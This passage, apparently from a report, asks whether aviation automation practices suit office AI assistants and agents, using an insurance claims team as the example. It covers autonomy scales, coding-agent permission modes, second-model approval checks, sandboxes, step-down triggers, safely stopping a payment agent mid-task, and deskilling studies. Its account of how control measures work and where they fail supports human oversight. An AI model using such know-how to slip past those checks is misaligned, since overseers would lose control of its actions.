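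The results are compatible, because the studies measured different things. Nyilasy and colleagues compared an AI teammate with a human one and asked about responsibility after something went wrong. Wiles and colleagues compared an AI employee with an AI tool and measured how carefully managers checked its work. If both findings hold up, someone with an AI "teammate" could check its work less carefully and still get most of the blame.

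Calling AI a teammate may do less harm when little depends on the output. *To LLM, or Not to LLM* (2026), an interview study, reports that designers and developers found the idea useful for brainstorming, where people treat everything as provisional. They became uneasy when AI contributed to real decisions and it was no longer obvious who was responsible for the outcome. Some delayed or avoided using capable systems for this reason. A decision letter to a policyholder belongs with the real decisions.

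Fuller (2026), in *Create an Onboarding Plan for AI Agents*, recommends treating agents more like employees than like new technology, with defined roles, clear boundaries, explicit accountability and regular evaluation, while humans remain responsible for oversight. This is mostly sensible, but none of it requires giving the agent a job title. Wiles and colleagues suggest that organisations that want AI employees could pair each agent with a person ultimately responsible for its work. The claims team could simply put that person on its chart and list the payment agent among the software they run.

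## The case that flying is a poor model for office work

Copying the airlines' practices, or even just their principle, assumes that flying is enough like office work for the lessons to carry over, which sceptics doubt. In *AI in medicine vs. aviation*, published on the doctors' website KevinMD, Lazarus (2026) replied to a fellow physician whose flight had landed itself in near-zero visibility. The physician wondered how long it would be before medicine handled its trickiest diagnoses the same way. Lazarus called the comparison dangerous because automatic landing does one narrow job on a fixed runway under explicit rules, whereas in medicine's hardest cases "the destination itself may be contested".

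### Work without an agreed right answer

At any point in a flight there is a correct height, speed and position, and the crew can check the aircraft's actual ones on their instruments. A diagnosis, a legal brief or a business strategy may have no correct version to check it against, partly because people disagree about what they want from it.

Cristancho (2024), in *Why It's Time to Reawaken Our Debates on the Aviation Analogy*, made a similar case about healthcare without mentioning AI. She argues that clinicians, unlike air crews, consult the patient before choosing a course of action, weigh safety against other aims, and sometimes bypass a protocol when that serves the patient better. She also cites interviews in which front-line doctors and nurses said that the people who coped best during the Covid-19 pandemic were those able to step away from their checklists.

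If this argument is right, it undermines monitoring in particular. Pilots compare the aircraft's path with the one they expect, but two competent managers can expect different things from the same strategy paper. A manager's disagreement with an AI draft therefore does not by itself show that the draft is wrong.

But Cristancho oversimplifies aviation. She writes that safety is an air crew's only priority, yet Degani and Wiener found that fuel costs and marketing also shaped cockpit rules. Office work is also more varied than the argument suggests. If the claims team rejects a claim for a burst pipe because it classed the damage as a slow leak, any handler who reads the file can see that the decision is wrong. Whether a policyholder took reasonable care of a bicycle is more debatable, and closer to Lazarus's contested destination.

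Asiana flight 214 crashed despite the predictable physics of flight because its crew misunderstood the automation. Airline automation rules largely address this kind of confusion, and a claims handler can be just as confused about an AI assistant. Lazarus nearly concedes this by ending the essay with a recommendation for a different aviation comparison, the pilot who knows when to trust the instruments and stays responsible while the machine flies. That comparison is close to the task-first approach, so Lazarus is objecting specifically to autoland as a model.

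### Errors that take months to surface

A pilot who drifts off the flight path can see the error on the instruments within seconds, although the Asiana crew were slow to react. An error in a memo may go unnoticed for months or forever.

Whether the claims team hears about an error depends largely on who loses by it. Someone with a valid claim may complain about a refusal, but many people will assume that the insurer knows its own policy. People who are overpaid by the payment agent have little reason to mention it.

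Delay also lets an error repeat. Suppose the assistant misreads one clause and therefore gets 1% of the team's 500 weekly claims wrong. If the first complaint takes three months to arrive, about 65 policyholders will have received wrong decisions by then. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) raises the same concern about managers who set an AI system's objectives and review only its overall results. This arrangement can handle large volumes, but managers find out late about harm to individuals.

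The sceptics' best argument is probably that office work lacks the constant feedback that helps monitoring work in a cockpit. Instruments continually show pilots their mistakes, but a handler who approves a bad letter gets no such correction. Aviation also has errors that take a long time to surface, such as the gap in Asiana's manuals about the autothrottle, which went uncorrected until the crash. Cockpit rules did little about it. An employer would have to create its own feedback, for instance by borrowing mainly from auditing and having a second handler decide a random sample of closed claims afresh each week.

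### Limits that nobody has certified

Pilots know in advance when they may not use autoland. *Perfect landing in blinding weather* (Thomas, 2019) gives the limits for a Boeing 747-400 as 25 knots of headwind, 25 of crosswind and 10 of tailwind.

Manufacturers have to justify such limits. Under EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.106 Performance demonstration* (2022), the average chance of touching down less than 60 metres past the start of the runway should be about one in a million, as should the chance of landing with the outer wheels more than 21 metres from the centre line. The acceptable chance rises to one in 100,000 when one condition, such as the aircraft's weight, is at its worst. Manufacturers show that they meet these requirements largely by simulation, and typically fly about 100 test landings to check that the simulation is accurate.

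No AI assistant comes with a manual like that. Ong and colleagues call it an open question whether generative AI can work within comparable boundaries. They add that older cockpit systems had standard alerts for when they were reaching their limits, while a language model can give wrong answers in the same confident tone as right ones.

In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured how much such a model's performance can vary. They wrote questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them, and kept those that at least one leading model got wrong at least once in four tries. Adding close variants of each brought the total to 544 questions. The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 85.8%.

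Much of that drop comes from multiplying probabilities. If four independent answers are each 97% likely to be right, all four will be right only about 89% of the time. Employers can easily overlook this when buying software. An employer who tries an assistant on a handful of claims will see something like the single-try figure, but a team that gives it similar claims every day relies on it to get every one right.

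The exam is weak evidence of how often an assistant would get a decision letter wrong, because it was built from questions that models had failed. Errors in visual perception caused 73% of the wrong answers, and these would matter more if the assistant had to judge photographs of damage. The exam also doesn't cover agents, which work through many steps. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026), which tested AI agents on aircraft emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit, found that they left out steps across repeated runs.

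Comparing 85.8% on deliberately awkward questions with a one-in-a-million landing would also be unfair. The two cases differ in how much people know about the conditions. Engineers can describe how winds, weights and runways vary, so they can simulate the combinations. Nobody has a similar description of everything a policyholder might put in a claim.

The insurer can test the assistant on its old claims, though. If the assistant made no errors on 300 representative closed claims, the insurer could be about 95% confident that the error rate on such claims was below 1%. This test is crude by aviation's standards but much better than nothing, and the insurer could repeat it for each type of claim.

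EASA's *CS AWO.A.ALS.113 General* (2022) allows higher wind limits for autoland in some conditions if the crew can rely on the view outside to detect a landing going wrong. The limit therefore depends partly on how easily a person can see the system failing. By the same reasoning, the team could let the assistant draft freely when the file is two pages long and restrict it when the file runs to three hundred.

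### Models that change within months

Any limits the insurer worked out would apply to one version of the assistant. *Training in robotic surgery, replicating the airline industry* notes that pilots' advanced training relates to a specific aircraft type. A type can stay in service for decades, while AI models last for months, sometimes weeks. Kelly and colleagues selected their questions in May and June 2026 using models that included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. By the time they published in late November, both models had successors.

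*Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) describes how this affects tests of how well people use AI. Some test questions depend on a model's habit of making a mistake that a careful person would catch. A new model, or new instructions to the old one, changes those habits in an unknown direction, so the testers have to measure them again. Likewise, a handler who has learned that the assistant overlooks handwritten notes may, after an update, be relying on outdated knowledge without realizing it.

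This is a serious problem for training people on a system's quirks, which is a large part of what pilots learn about an aircraft type. It matters far less for unaided practice. The same paper points out that people's results with the AI switched off do not depend on the model. The insurer could compare letters a handler wrote alone in March with ones from September, even if it installed new software in between. A task-first rule would also still apply after an update.

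Employers can also delay updates a little. Where the supplier allows it, the team could stay on one version for a few months and rerun its 300 closed claims on the new version before switching.

### When the person costs more than the errors

Even if airline-style rules would work in an office, they might not be worth paying for. Where AI does a task better than the person, keeping the person as a fallback may cost more than it saves and may make the results worse.

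Some evidence supports this. *Humanwashing* (2026), a critique of the phrase "human in the loop", cites a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies. In the review, people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone, although combining them did help where the AI did not outperform people. Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* describes a study of hundreds of professional radiologists in which those with an AI tool did about as well as those without it, even though the tool alone outperformed roughly three-quarters of them. The radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own judgement, and did not account for how often both rested on the same information.

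Checking an AI assistant's work becomes harder to justify financially as the assistant improves, because each check is less likely to prevent an error. Suppose a check takes £2 of a claims handler's time and catches 60% of errors. If the assistant is wrong on one claim in ten, checking prevents an error in 6% of claims, so each prevented error costs about £33. If the assistant is wrong on one claim in a hundred, each prevented error costs about £333, and the insurer would save money by not checking claims smaller than that.

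Getting people to check properly is harder still. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, who found that the pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable. On the figures above, a handler on a bonus for correct results gains from checking only in the rare case where it catches an error, so the bonus has to be about £333 to justify £2 of effort. The insurer would owe that bonus on every correct claim, including those that were right before anyone checked. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves more generally that if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of sustaining any effort grows without limit as AI's error rate approaches zero. It then looks for payment schemes that avoid this.

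The usual reply is that someone still has to notice failures and answer for them. Communications of the ACM's *The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot*, which argues for learning from aviation, accepts that machines may be more accurate at some predictive and diagnostic tasks, but argues for keeping a person in charge so that it is clear who is accountable. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) also cites research in which people put less effort into finding things out when AI often made the decision. A company might therefore do better to leave the decision with its staff even where the AI predicts better. For example, a handler who has to decide about a leak may phone the plumber and learn something that isn't in the assistant's draft.

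Formal accountability offers little protection, however. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) looked at 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence, where a human fallback should have been most useful. With one form of assistance, people adopted the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

The reply shows that someone must answer for the system and look for its failures, but not that someone must check every case. An insurer can separate these two duties more easily than an airline, where a single undetected failure can kill everyone aboard. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests matching human involvement to the stakes, with a person approving individual decisions above a certain value or where the people affected are vulnerable. On this basis, the team leader could answer for the agent's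 small payments by auditing a sample of them, while handlers decided the large claims themselves. The substitution argument is convincing for an £80 payment but much weaker for a refusal that leaves a family paying for a flooded house, because most of that loss falls on the family and would not appear in the insurer's calculation.

### Work that can wait

The biggest practical difference favours the office. An aircraft cannot stop in the air while its crew works out what is wrong, but a handler who cannot follow a draft can leave it until the afternoon, ask the policyholder for another document, or start again from the file.

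A step-down rule is easier to follow in an office than in a cockpit. Pilots have to act before they analyse the problem, but handlers can think first, and stepping down delays them by perhaps half an hour.

They also have time for an independent second opinion. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared the usual arrangement, in which a person decides after seeing the AI's recommendation, with one in which the person and the AI judge the case separately and a human approves the final choice. Separate judgements gave better results than AI advice, even advice that came with explanations, except when the people were no more accurate than a coin flip. The claims team could copy this by having every handler decide before opening the draft, as new handlers already do as an exercise, and passing the claim to a colleague if the two decisions disagree.

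Some office work cannot wait or be undone. Once the agent has paid a claim, the team may be unable to recover the money, though it could hold larger payments for a day. A busy handler may not feel free to pause over a claim. And nobody redoes a letter without a reason to think it is wrong, so slow feedback also reduces the advantage of being able to redo work.

If employers reject the airline model, they need something in its place, and the sceptics' suggestions are thin. Cristancho proposes colonies of bees and ants, whose members take over one another's jobs in a crisis. That may help a hospital redeploy its nurses, but it offers little guidance on whether to trust a draft letter. Cachon's suggestion is more useful. He thinks people need to learn which tasks to leave to AI and when to step in, a skill that Wharton compares to ordinary management judgement. A team would still have to write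 down who checks what, and for that the airline practices remain a reasonable place to start, with these adjustments:

| Difference | Flying | Office work | Effect on airline practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task structure | Agreed destination and a measurable correct path | The right answer may be open to dispute | Weakens monitoring where people cannot agree on what to expect |
| Feedback | Instruments show a deviation within seconds | An error may surface months later or never | Weakens monitoring unless the employer audits finished work |
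| Known limits | The flight manual states tested limits | The employer has to estimate limits from its own cases | Weakens rules on when to use which level of automation |
| Pace of change | An aircraft type can last for decades | Models change within months | Weakens training on one system, and strengthens the case for unaided practice as a stable measure of skill |
| Cost of a failure | One failure can kill everyone aboard | Some errors cost less than the check | Weakens constant monitoring of low-value tasks |
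| Time | The aircraft cannot stop | Most work can wait, or a second person can redo it | Strengthens step-down rules and independent checks |

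## Whether levels and step-down rules can be written for AI assistants and agents

Stepping down is easier in an office than in a cockpit, but a team still has to know which level it is leaving and which it is moving to. Airlines mostly gave up fixed levels because their equipment did not fit a single order. Researchers, software companies and employers' groups have kept writing scales for AI, and the claims team could borrow one if its levels were truly ordered, so that each higher level gave the AI more freedom without removing any. If a scale mixes separate settings, such as what the AI may read, what it may do and who approves, moving down a level could tighten one setting and loosen another.

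### From ten levels to four functions

The best-known scale comes from Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who devised it in 1978 for operating undersea equipment by remote control. In its usual form it has ten levels:

1. The person does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
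6. It carries out its suggestion unless the person vetoes it within a set time.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it.
10. It acts alone and ignores the person.

Levels 2 to 4 differ in how many options the person sees, levels 5 and 6 in how the person consents, and levels 7 to 9 in what the person learns afterwards. An agent that asks before every payment but never gives a reason would be at level 5. An agent that pays without asking, then reports every payment with the evidence for it, would be at level 7. A team leader trying to catch wrong payments might well prefer the level 7 agent.

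*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides work into four functions, each of which can have its own level of automation: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. The claims assistant gathers and analyses nearly everything, suggests a decision and carries out nothing, while the payment agent is near the top level on all four. Calling the assistant "medium" and the agent "high" would hide the fact that both read the file for the handler and could make the same mistake about a burst pipe.

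The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) used separate scales for information, decisions and actions. Its panel favoured a lot of automation for gathering and presenting information, and for decisions that involved little uncertainty or risk. For riskier decisions, it thought automation should at most suggest an option. An insurer could follow this advice by letting AI settle an £80 claim but only suggest a decision on a flooded house. However, the panel specified that the automation of information should be reliable, and an assistant that misreads plumbers' reports does not meet that condition.

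### A scale for AI agents

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent's design lets it operate without the user. It names each of its five levels after the user's role.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | How the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps on request while the user plans and runs the work | Controls everything |
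| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Edits the agent's work or takes it over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for the user's knowledge and preferences | Pauses the agent or requests changes, but may be unable to take over |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it gets stuck or reaches a consequential action | Approves, rejects or supplies something missing, such as a password |
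| 5 | Observer | Does everything itself | Reads the log and can use an emergency off switch |

A single agent can work at different levels of autonomy with the same model, tools and request. Asked for a report on how generative AI has affected the US economy, it suggests search terms at level 1 while the user does the research, and at level 5 it delivers a finished report. Autonomy is therefore something a developer chooses, and a very capable agent can still have little of it.

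This scale is closer to a true ladder than Sheridan and Verplank's, because the user does less at every step. But it also combines features that a developer could separate. An agent could lead the work, as at level 3, and still let the user take over at any time, as at level 2. For a team that wants a step-down rule, the ability to take over matters more than who drew up the plan. Levels 4 and 5 may also differ little in practice. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that needs only a simple approval to go ahead may be about as risky as one that needs no approval.

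Other frameworks use the five levels or define their own. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses them to help sort a company's in-house agents by risk. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) has five levels based on how much accountability an organisation is willing to accept. At the lowest level, a person calls on the agent for one action at a time and can correct any mistake directly. At higher levels, there is less supervision and mistakes are harder to reverse.

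Supervision and reversibility can vary independently. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, argue that whether an action can be undone depends on the action, not on who authorised it. A claims handler who tells an agent to make one payment is fully in charge, but the insurer may still never get the money back.

Safin and Balta therefore pair the autonomy levels with a second scale for what an agent can reach and change, which they call agency (a different sense from the human agency in Ong and colleagues' grid). At the lowest level, the agent works only with material the user supplies. Higher levels add, in order, safe internal tools, read-only access to outside sources, the power to make changes that are easy to undo, and the power to make changes that are hard to undo, such as payments. They expect a trade-off between the two scales, because people have fewer chances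 to correct an agent that works with less supervision, so it should have less power to do damage. The insurer's payment agent is at or near the top of both scales, which they consider the hardest combination to deploy. The agent is tolerable mainly because its payments are small.

### Permission modes and company stages

Software developers already choose between levels of this kind. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has six permission modes, and Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes each by what the agent can do without asking the user.

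| Mode | What runs without asking |
|---|---|
| Manual | Reading only |
| Accept edits | Reading, editing files and common file commands |
| Plan | Reading, plus commands that a second AI model approves; edits wait until the user accepts a plan |
| Auto | Everything, subject to checks by the second model |
| Don't ask | Only tools with advance approval; the software refuses the rest |
| Bypass permissions | Almost everything |

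The manual, accept edits, auto and bypass modes run roughly from least to most autonomous, but "don't ask" has no clear place among them. It could rank near the top because it never interrupts the user, or at the bottom because it refuses unusual actions that the user could approve in manual mode.

The modes also don't determine what an action can reach once it runs. A sandbox controls that separately by limiting the files and networks available to the agent. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two layers of control for its coding agent, Codex: what the agent can technically do, and when it has to ask for approval. Another setting determines whether a person or a reviewing AI answers those requests. A user can combine the least supervision with the least power by setting Codex never to ask and restricting it to reading.

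OpenAI uses these separate controls on its own staff's agents. Codex must stay inside the sandbox, where it can reach the web destinations OpenAI expects it to need but requires approval for unfamiliar ones. A reviewing AI handles approvals within those limits. An employer that sets no rules of its own gets the supplier's default, which can change. Claude Code used to start in manual mode, but Anthropic has since made auto mode the usual starting point for interactive sessions.

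Employers' own policies tend to assign a level to the company instead of the task. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance, Responsible Use, and Employment Decision-Making*, a template from the US employers' association AAIM, has four stages, and a company keeps the sections for its own stage and every stage below it. Stage 1 companies let staff use whatever AI tools they like, and stage 2 companies have a list of approved tools. At stage 3, AI is built into existing systems and can access company data. At stage 4, AI takes actions itself.

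The template's stages work as a cumulative set of duties, because each adds rules and removes none, but they do not work as a scale of autonomy. The first two concern who approves a tool, the third what it can read, and the fourth what it can do. A company could easily have an agent that makes payments but no list of approved tools. The template would sensibly require it to write the list. But it would also place the whole claims team at stage 4 because of its payment agent, and that stage would not specify what a handler should do with a draft letter.

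The template's rules for agents are more useful than its stages. They require advance approval of what the agent may do, a log of its actions, a way to stop it, and human confirmation before anything consequential or irreversible. They don't specify when someone should stop the agent. The rule that a qualified person must verify all AI output before anyone relies on it also conflicts somewhat with the later section on agents, which allows for actions that nobody reviewed.

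For each task, the claims team's rule should state what the AI may read, what it may do and who approves the result. The team can keep words such as "collaborator" and "approver" for explaining its systems to new staff.

### When pilots step down, and when they don't

A step-down rule needs a trigger, a lower setting and someone able to work at that setting. The FAA's 2022 circular gives four examples of a pilot dealing with a flight path problem, and the right response differs in each.

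In one example, the pilot changes the route in the flight computer and expects a level right turn at constant speed. Instead, the aircraft starts rolling left, adding power and pitching up. The pilot immediately disconnects the autopilot and autothrottle and flies back to the intended path by hand.

In another, the automation managing the descent is not holding the path as expected, so the pilot leaves the autopilot on but switches to a simpler mode that holds a chosen rate of descent. In a third, the pilot sees the speed building during a descent and simply extends the speedbrakes, the panels on the wings that add drag.

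The remaining example shows the risk of stepping down too readily. The aircraft is slightly below the path and losing speed, which would normally call for action. But then a warning sounds for wind shear, a sudden and dangerous change in the wind, and the flight guidance switches to escape commands. The pilot decides not to interfere. A rule to disconnect the automation whenever the aircraft left its path would have made things worse.

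All four pilots know what the aircraft should be doing and can see that it is doing something else, so they know there is a problem. They understand the system well enough to tell whether the automation is the cause. An office rule also has to allow for the fact that the AI may be right and the person wrong.

### Finding a trigger when the draft reads well

"Stop when you no longer understand what it is doing" is a reasonable trigger in a cockpit, where trouble usually shows on the instruments. It works poorly for a drafting assistant, because a wrong letter can be easy to understand. The letter that refused a burst-pipe claim as a slow leak was clear and quoted the policy accurately, so a handler would have had no reason to feel confused by it.

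One alternative is to have the AI stop when it is unsure. Safin and Balta call this escalation, and describe a public-sector system that sorts incoming documents and emails them to the right department. At first, an expert could check every item before it went out. As the sorting improved, the designers dropped that check and sent only low-confidence items to an expert. This approach suits a system whose confidence scores people can compare with the results, but it suits a language model less well because its wrong answers can sound confident. An assistant's reported uncertainty should be one trigger for handing work to a person, but not the only one.

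The claims team would do better with triggers that don't depend on how the letter reads, including some that apply before anyone opens a draft. The FAA wants crews trained to recognise when they should not engage a system at all, such as when it has a known fault. If the assistant often misreads scanned reports and a claim depends on one, the handler should decide the claim without a draft.

Other triggers come from comparing the draft with something outside it. A handler who has recorded the expected decision beforehand can see when the draft departs from it, much as a pilot who has a picture of the correct path spots a deviation. A reasonableness check, a quick test of whether an output is plausible given what else is known, would catch a £9,000 repair to a garden shed. The handler also has good reason to stop if the draft includes a fact they cannot find in the file.

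Some problems show up only across many claims, so the team also needs a trigger based on counting. Claude Code has a built-in trigger that pauses auto mode and goes back to asking the user if the second model blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. This works only if someone is there to answer. When the agent runs unattended and can't ask, it skips the blocked action and continues with the rest of its work.

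The team could count wrong drafts instead. Suppose a second handler checks a random 20 drafts each week, and two wrong drafts trigger a step-down. If the assistant's true error rate is 1%, chance alone will trigger a step-down in about 1.7% of weeks, or roughly once a year. If the error rate jumps to 10%, the chance of a step-down is 61% in the first week and 85% by the end of the second. At 3%, a step-down would take about eight weeks on average. The check would therefore catch a sudden failure, such as one caused by a bad software update, much sooner than a modest decline.

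The lower setting has to turn off the function that failed. If the assistant misread the plumber's report, a handler who wrote the letter by hand from the assistant's summary would do more of the work but still rely on the same mistake, like the Asiana pilot who took over the steering but not the speed.

Handlers also need the skill and time to work without the assistant. The National Research Council panel recommended that recovery from a failure not depend on skills that are likely to fade, which is a problem for any rule that ends with a handler writing letters alone. If writing a letter without a draft takes an extra 20 minutes, turning off the assistant for all 500 weekly claims would add nearly 17 hours to each handler's week. The team would do better to turn it off only for the kinds of claim affected and let the least urgent ones wait.

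### Stopping an agent halfway through a task

When a pilot disconnects the autopilot, the aircraft keeps flying and the instruments show its position, but stopping an agent may leave half-finished work in several systems. Suppose the payment agent marks a claim as settled, emails the policyholder and then makes the payment. If someone stops it after the email, the policyholder is expecting money that will not arrive, and the file shows nothing left to do. If someone stops it after the payment but before it has recorded the payment, a handler might pay the claim again.

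When a team tells an agent to stop, the team also needs to know how far the agent got and who will finish the job. The log helps if it covers every system the agent touched. Like a pilot handing over control, an agent should also leave a short summary for each open claim. Feng and colleagues list smooth handovers and the design of the off switch among their open questions.

It is easier to design the task so that stopping does little harm. Safin and Balta recommend "write staging," in which the agent prepares a change as a draft or pending record and a later step makes it final. The payment agent could hold its payments until the next morning and send no emails until the payments go out. Anyone who stopped it during the day would have a list of pending payments to approve or delete.

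The stop should also be a technical control. In Claude Code's auto mode, a user can, for example, type "don't push" to forbid uploading code to a shared repository, and the second model will block that action. But Anthropic warns that the instruction can be lost when the software condenses a long conversation, and recommends a fixed rule for anything that needs a guarantee. For the same reason, the team leader should be able to withdraw the agent's access to the payment system rather than rely on telling it to stop.

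### Amazon's disputed sign-off rule

In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that, after outages, an Amazon memo required senior sign-off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied having such a requirement and said only one of the incidents involved AI.

If the newspaper was right, Amazon responded to the outages by changing only who approves the work. Engineers could still use the same tools to make the same changes. That is a quick way to step down, but it moves work to senior engineers and helps only if they can spot the errors. The trigger would also be hard to apply, because "AI-assisted" could mean anything from a change written entirely by an agent to one where an engineer asked a chatbot a question. If most changes involved some AI, the rule would cover nearly everything.

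If Amazon was right, requiring senior sign-off on AI-assisted changes would have missed most of the incidents, because they did not involve AI. Requiring sign-off based on how much damage a change could do, whether or not AI helped write it, would have covered more of them.

The accounts also differ on how large a part AI played, and an employer can settle that only with good records. For each wrong decision, the claims team should record whether the assistant or the agent was involved, what it got wrong and who approved the result. Otherwise the team will not know whether AI is causing the errors, and may step down from a tool that did not cause them.

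### A clause for the claims team

To choose its starting settings, the team could adapt a test that Feng and colleagues propose. It would run the AI on closed claims with no human help and see whether it reached the accuracy the team wanted. If not, it would add human involvement one step at a time until it did. The clause could then read:

An insurance claims team could write its rules as follows. The assistant may read the claim file and the policy and draft a decision letter, which the handler named on the claim approves and sends. The agent may read the file, decide claims of up to £200 and prepare the payments, which stay pending until the next working day. A handler decides anything larger. The team leader is responsible for the agent's payments and can cut off its access to the payment system. Handlers decide without a draft if the type of claim is on the team's list of known weak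 spots. Before opening a draft, the handler notes the decision they expect and the main reason. If the draft reaches a different decision, a colleague decides the claim from the file. If the draft relies on a fact that is not in the file or a policy clause that does not fit, the handler puts it aside and works from the file. A second handler checks 20 randomly chosen drafts each week. If two or more reach the wrong decision, the team leader turns off drafting for the types of claim involved until the team knows why. Anyone on the team may stop the agent. Pending payments then stay pending, and nobody pays an open claim by hand until someone has checked what the agent already did.

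Under item 4, disagreements go to a colleague because of the wind-shear example. A handler who disagrees with a draft knows that one of the two is wrong, but not which. The £200 limit and the sample of 20 are guesses that the team should revise once it has some results.

### What would show that the clause works

A low number of step-downs could mean that the drafts are good or that nobody is following the clause. The team should therefore look at the wrong drafts in its weekly sample and count how often a trigger went off before the letter was sent. This requires keeping the assistant's original drafts, including those that handlers put aside. The team should also count how often handlers stepped down from a correct draft, and check whether the decisions they then made were right. If handlers regularly replace good drafts with worse decisions, the triggers are too sensitive.

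Checking 20 drafts a week for a year would cover about 1,000 drafts. If 3% were wrong, the team would have about 30 errors, enough to show whether the triggers catch most of them or hardly any.

Showing that the clause reduces the number of wrong letters would be much harder. The fairest test would be to give the clause to half the handlers first and compare the two groups. If the clause cut wrong decisions from 4% to 2%, the insurer would need to check about 1,140 letters from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At 20 letters a week, that would take more than two years, and the assistant would probably have changed several times by then. A large insurer with many teams could finish the test in a few weeks.

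Nobody appears to have done this for the scales that employers might copy. Feng and colleagues offer theirs as a way to think about design. Safin and Balta describe how their document-sorting system moved from routine checks to escalation, but they don't give error rates from before and after the change. The claims team can borrow their distinctions, but it will have to test for itself whether its triggers catch problems.

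## Whether practice without AI keeps skills, and when that is worth the cost

Several of the claims team's step-down rules end with a handler deciding a claim from the file, which works only if the handler still knows how. Airlines have pilots fly by hand on ordinary flights to keep their skills, and an employer could require some work without AI for the same reason. Whether it should depends on whether skill falls when people use AI, whether unaided practice prevents the fall, and whether anyone still needs the skill. People often confuse these questions, for example by treating evidence that skills fall as evidence that AI-free days maintain them.

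### Experienced doctors in Poland and Norway

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics that began using AI in late 2021 to spot growths. The clinics were in a trial, so doctors had the AI on some days and not on others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

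Before the clinics bought the AI, doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. Afterwards, when they worked without it, they found one in 22.4% of 648, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had 28 years' experience on average, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. With the AI on, they found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations, which was no better than their rate before the clinics bought it.

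The study has no comparison group of clinics that went without AI, so anything else that changed that winter could explain the fall. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, the clinics took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. In Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggested that the heavier workload alone could have lowered detection. Osmani also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and wondered whether they had just changed their habits. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed.

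A Norwegian trial found no such fall. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The doctors found at least one growth of 5 mm or more in 29.7% of examinations before the AI was introduced and 30.0% after it was removed. Pedersen and colleagues also cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline.

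The two matching percentages are reassuring, but less so than they appear. For the six experienced doctors, the results are compatible with anything from a fall of about five percentage points to a rise of about two. On average, the seven less experienced doctors did their last phase about 17 months after their first, so ordinary learning could have hidden a loss of skill.

The two studies also measured different situations. The Polish doctors were switching between working with and without AI from day to day, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may disappear some time after people stop using AI. If so, the Polish doctors' attention probably declined more than their ability. Budzyń and colleagues suspect something similar and cite an experiment in which doctors reading mammograms detected less when they expected AI support.

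The Polish arrangement is more relevant to employers, because hardly any company plans to take the AI away. A claims handler who works from AI drafts all week may read the file less carefully when a claim comes without one, even if their skills haven't declined.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and doctors' reasoning, Sánchez (2026) concludes that the evidence of harm from relying on AI comes from single or weakly designed studies and does not establish how large or lasting the effects are. That seems right. Employers should treat deskilling among experienced staff as a real possibility and measure it, without assuming it has already happened.

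### The thinking fades before the hand-flying

Pilots have a longer record of working with automation, and their skills do not all fade at the same rate. Leonidov describes an experiment by Casner and colleagues (2014) in which experienced pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. Their hand-flying, such as holding a height and heading, was largely intact even after long periods with little practice. Their thinking skills had held up less well, and with the navigation systems off they struggled to keep track of the situation and diagnose problems quickly. Research from the 1970s had found much the same after breaks from flying. Pilots kept well-learned control skills but within a few months got worse at carrying out procedures from memory and working out figures.

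Office work is much closer to the thinking skills that faded in pilots than to the hand-flying skills that lasted. A claims handler has no equivalent of holding a heading. The job is to work out from a file what happened, notice what does not fit and apply the policy. The finding that thinking skills fade therefore applies fairly directly to office work, and the survival of hand-flying skills offers employers little reassurance, although nobody has repeated the experiment with claims files.

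Handlers need to practise reading the file and making the decision themselves. Typing out a letter after the assistant has already made the decision would exercise the wrong skill.

### People who are still learning

New staff may not have the skills that practice without AI is meant to keep. The Next Web's *Never-skilling* calls this a more awkward problem than deskilling, because companies are already hiring fewer of the people it affects.

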